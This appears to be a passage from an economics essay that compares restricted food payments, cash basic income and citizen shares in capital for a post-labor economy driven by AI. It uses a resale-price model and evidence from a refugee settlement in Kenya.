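Locking $500 costs the household about $20, but locking $1,000 without resale costs it about $510. If everything is locked and resale is impossible, the formula gives zero, because the household could not pay for a home or a bus fare. If resale is possible, the household eats $390 of food, the same amount it would with cash, and sells the rest at a loss.

The formula favors vouchers in one way, because it assumes that people spend 30 cents of every extra dollar on food, whereas American households spend about 10 cents. If the household instead needed $289 of food and spent a tenth of any money above that on more food, it would still choose $390 of food out of $1,300 in cash. But the package with $800 locked would be worth only about $980 without resale. With resale, it would be worth about $1,140, the same as before.

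A locked share is much easier to live with when it can buy more kinds of goods. If the locked money also paid for housing and utilities, and the household wanted to spend 70% of its budget on these and food, the government could lock up to $910 without making the household worse off. Australia's card locked 80% of most recipients' benefits but blocked only alcohol, gambling, gift cards and cash. A food card that locked the same share would do far more harm.

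### When few people can buy the vouchers

The price of 60 cents assumes that enough people have cash to spare. In their study of refugees in Kenya, Siu and colleagues work out what sets the resale price when some households live entirely on food money and others have an income. With the preferences used here, the price of a dollar of resold food is

(0.3 × *E* × *w*) / (0.7 × *D* × *T*)

Here *E* households have an income of *w* each, and *D* dependent households receive *T* in food money. The top of the fraction is what people with incomes spend on food, all of it on the cheaper resold food. The bottom is the amount of food that dependent households want to sell. The price cannot rise above one dollar, because buyers would then go to the shops.

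Suppose that in a group of 100 households, those with incomes have $4,000 a month and the others receive $1,300 in food money. If 50 households have incomes, resold food fetches the full shop price and the restriction does no harm. If 30 have incomes, a dollar of food sells for about 57 cents. If only 10 do, it sells for about 15 cents, and each dependent household gets about $133 for $910 of food. Resale would therefore work worst when the most households depended on it. Rich households also spend a smaller share of their income on food than this example assumes, which would lower the price further, though restaurants might buy some of the surplus.

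The refugee settlement is the closest real case to an economy without wages. Only 5.9% of the adults surveyed had paid work, typically for about $49 a month. Resold food still kept most of its value, partly because Kenyans living nearby also bought it. A national scheme would have few such outside buyers.

The refugees' $14 a month was supposed to buy just enough calories, yet 69% of households with restricted money resold food in the month before the survey and 78% bartered it. They often traded maize and wheat flour for greens or cooking charcoal. As the model predicts, households without the restriction ate about as well and spent about a quarter more on other things. They also reported greater well-being, but that result is less certain because it weakened in one of the researchers' checks.

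These people were extremely poor, and 73% of the households surveyed were severely short of food. A rich country could pay much more, but a larger food-only payment would not solve the problem, because people would not want the extra food.

### What abundance changes

Many forecasts of a post-labor economy assume that machines will make necessities cheap. Suppose the price of the food the household wants falls from $390 to $39. A government could then guarantee that food for very little, but hardly anyone would need the guarantee, since a small cash income would cover the cost. An $800 voucher would buy about 20 times as much food as the household wanted, so almost all of the voucher would be worthless to the household.

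Land would not become plentiful in the same way. More machines can bake more bread, but they cannot put more homes beside the same park. Weitzman's comparison of prices with equal rations helps here, because it separates the two kinds of goods. Let *A* be the average amount people would take if the good were free, and *x* the average amount available. In Weitzman's model the price settles at a level that closes this gap, so his condition for prices to beat rationing becomes

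*V*[*ε*] > (*A* − *x*)² × *V*[*λ*]

As before, *V*[*ε*] reflects differences in need and *V*[*λ*] reflects the gap between rich and poor. If bread is so plentiful that people already have nearly all they want, *A* − *x* is close to zero, and prices work better than rations no matter how unequal incomes are.

City housing is different. Suppose residents would take 60 square metres on average if space were free, with a standard deviation of 8, but the city has only 40 per person. Equal rations then have an average squared error of 64. Prices have an error of 16 where incomes are fairly equal and *λ* has a standard deviation of 0.2. Where incomes are very unequal and the standard deviation of *λ* is 0.8, their error is 256, so equal rations work much better.

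Abundance weakens the case for food cards, but there may still be a case for rationing homes if a few machine owners are very rich and everyone else lives on a modest payment.

A larger cash income for everyone would narrow that gap, and a tax on land could help pay for it. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) explain in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that such a tax does little economic damage, because the amount of land stays the same whatever the rate. If a government taxed away all the rent from land and shared it equally, a household that used an average amount would get back what it paid. People who used more would pay those who used less, without any need for rationing.

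The revenue might be modest at first. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, a share that has barely changed historically and may take a long time to rise.

### Income when labor loses its value

Korinek and Juelfs call labor economically redundant when machines can do a person's work for less than it costs to keep the person alive. Someone with no savings could not then survive on wages, however hard she worked. The median American family's net worth equals only about two years of its income. No private insurer sells protection against this risk, so Korinek and Juelfs see public payments as a substitute for insurance.

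Today they would give benefits mainly to people with low incomes. If most people needed support, limiting benefits to the needy would save little money, and officials would find it harder to check income from capital than from wages. They therefore recommend a basic income that starts small and grows with the share of national income that does not come from work, so the payment would rise automatically if machines took a larger share.

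Korinek and Juelfs also argue against requiring people to work for the payment. A work requirement makes sense only if work benefits others or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. Citizens disagree about what those benefits are, and there may be better ways to provide them. The Korean health ministry's plan for a participation income would have to meet one of those two conditions.

A government that restricted money to food purchases would need to show that what recipients buy matters to others, or that recipients misjudge their own needs. It would also need to show that the restriction works better than a label or a lower price. Trials and purchase records give some evidence that restrictions have small effects on what people eat, but almost no support for restricting most of a household's income.

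The two economists estimate that giving everyone on earth $100 a year would have cost $790 billion in 2022, about what the world's ten most profitable companies had earned the year before. The one use they see for giving goods instead of cash is in autocratic states, where citizens might need to receive part of such a payment as goods because their rulers might take the cash.

### Cash or control of capital

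In June 2026, Trammell and Ho recast the debate about sharing wealth after human-level AI as a choice between cash and help in kind. With help in kind, the government would provide control over the capital that produced most income, rather than groceries.

Trammell and Ho arrange the proposals by how much control citizens would have. With a basic income, citizens influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund gives citizens more control, because the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Personal shares let citizens vote and collect dividends themselves. To show how far the idea could go, Trammell and Ho imagine machines that their individual owners could switch off, much as workers on strike withdraw their labor. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and that the risks would be immense.

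A government could instead pay cash and let people buy shares, just as it could replace food stamps with cash. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might not. People may save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they grew up in a world where they could always earn a wage. Widely held capital may limit the political power of a few owners, which is also their reason for restricting sales of shares. The state may also be able to invest for people more cheaply than they could themselves, for example because only large investors can buy into private companies.

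The evidence on food does not settle whether people would save too little. Recipients in most trials spent cash sensibly, but budgeting for a month's shopping is much easier than making savings last for decades. The argument about political power depends on whether the shares carry votes, because shares without votes would give people an income but no say in how companies behave. The argument about cost supports a common fund more than hundreds of millions of personal accounts, but with a fund, citizens would still depend on the state for access to their capital.

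### One payer for most of the income

A household with wages can often ignore a change to the list of permitted goods. When ten American states stopped SNAP from covering soda, most recipients could still buy it with other money. A household whose entire income comes on a food card has no other money, so it can't buy an item taken off the list unless it can resell something.

The payer could also raise the locked share. If it kept the payment at $1,300 but raised the locked part from $500 to $800, a household that could not resell would lose the equivalent of about $220 a month, even though the budget had not been cut. Linking the payment to national income, as Korinek and Juelfs suggest, would not prevent this, so a law that protected the amount would also need to cap the locked share and prevent changes to the list of what the locked money can buy.

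Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own profits. The payer might also run short of money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as the United Kingdom that uses AI owned abroad. The profits leave as licence fees. Taxes on company profits, robots or computing largely miss these fees, but a tax on the revenue earned in the country, or on the fees as they leave, reaches them. In the model, a state's debt grows without limit if it promises a universal income on too narrow a tax base. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a reason to work out who will fund the payments before deciding what form they should take.

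Late payment is a more ordinary danger. In the Kenyan settlement, the money was due on the 10th of each month, but about 30% of the time it came after the 15th. Everyone ran short at once, so neighbours could not help each other and families bought food on credit. Shopkeepers held the payment cards of 97% of the indebted households, usually along with the PINs. One refugee who got rotten fish and beans from his creditor told the researchers, "It is sometimes like we are in a prison."

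This dependence helps explain why about 85% of households with unrestricted money still resold or bartered food. Only 39% of them said they preferred unrestricted money, while 59% thought the two kinds were much the same.

### How the designs compare

If $300 of the household's $1,300 can be spent only on food and the rest is cash, the household loses nothing. A household that wants to spend only 15% of its budget on food would lose about $26 a month. A government could keep such losses small by restricting less money than most frugal households already spend on the listed goods.

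The restriction may also help win political support, since many Americans told researchers they would give more in necessities than in cash. Even a slightly larger payment would make up for the frugal household's $26. The danger is that a later government could raise the locked share.

**Limits that people choose.** A person could lock part of her own payment for rent or food and remove the lock with, say, a week's notice. Someone without wages would need the option to remove the lock more than the Philippine savings bank's customers did, because she might have no other money in an emergency. But the Australian card protected some women's money better than a removable lock would, because a partner can demand that she remove the lock.

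A ban on borrowing against future payments, which Trammell and Ho consider, would be hard to enforce, because a shopkeeper who holds the borrower's card can collect the debt himself even if courts refuse to. A strict ban would also have taken away the refugees' only safety net when payments came late. Punctual payments, small official advances and quick replacement of cards would do more to prevent dependence on shopkeepers.

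Giving people shares they cannot sell leaves their daily spending unrestricted. Growiec and colleagues argue that the shares must stay untransferable, because their effect on inequality would collapse if people could sell them and others could accumulate them. Shares also keep pace with a growing capital stock without a rule for adjusting payments.

The amounts would have to be far larger than anyone now proposes. At a 5% dividend, a person would need $312,000 of shares to receive $1,300 a month, or $15,600 a year. Senator Sanders's proposed fund would pay about $1,000 a year.

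Economists also disagree about which companies will earn the money. In Growiec and colleagues' model, AI software becomes so plentiful that its share of income shrinks towards zero, while nearly all income goes to physical capital such as computers and robots. Wossnig treats profit from AI software as the surplus that lasts, and thinks it could grow from about an eighth of output to a quarter or more. Growiec and colleagues largely leave monopoly power out of their model, which may explain much of the difference. Nobody knows which is right, so a locked holding in a broad index fund is safer than one in a few AI companies.

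If people may sell their computing capacity, the buyers would mostly be companies, so the price would not collapse when households lost their wages, whereas the price of resold food would. If physical capital earns most of the income, a proportional share of the world's computers could be valuable. But households would still have to sell their shares to pay the rent, at a price that changes from month to month.

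A government could give people the same stake in computing without that work. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan, published by Larsen and colleagues in 2026, to cap the total number of robots and computers, sell companies permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Companies could trade the permits, and households could spend the dividend on anything.
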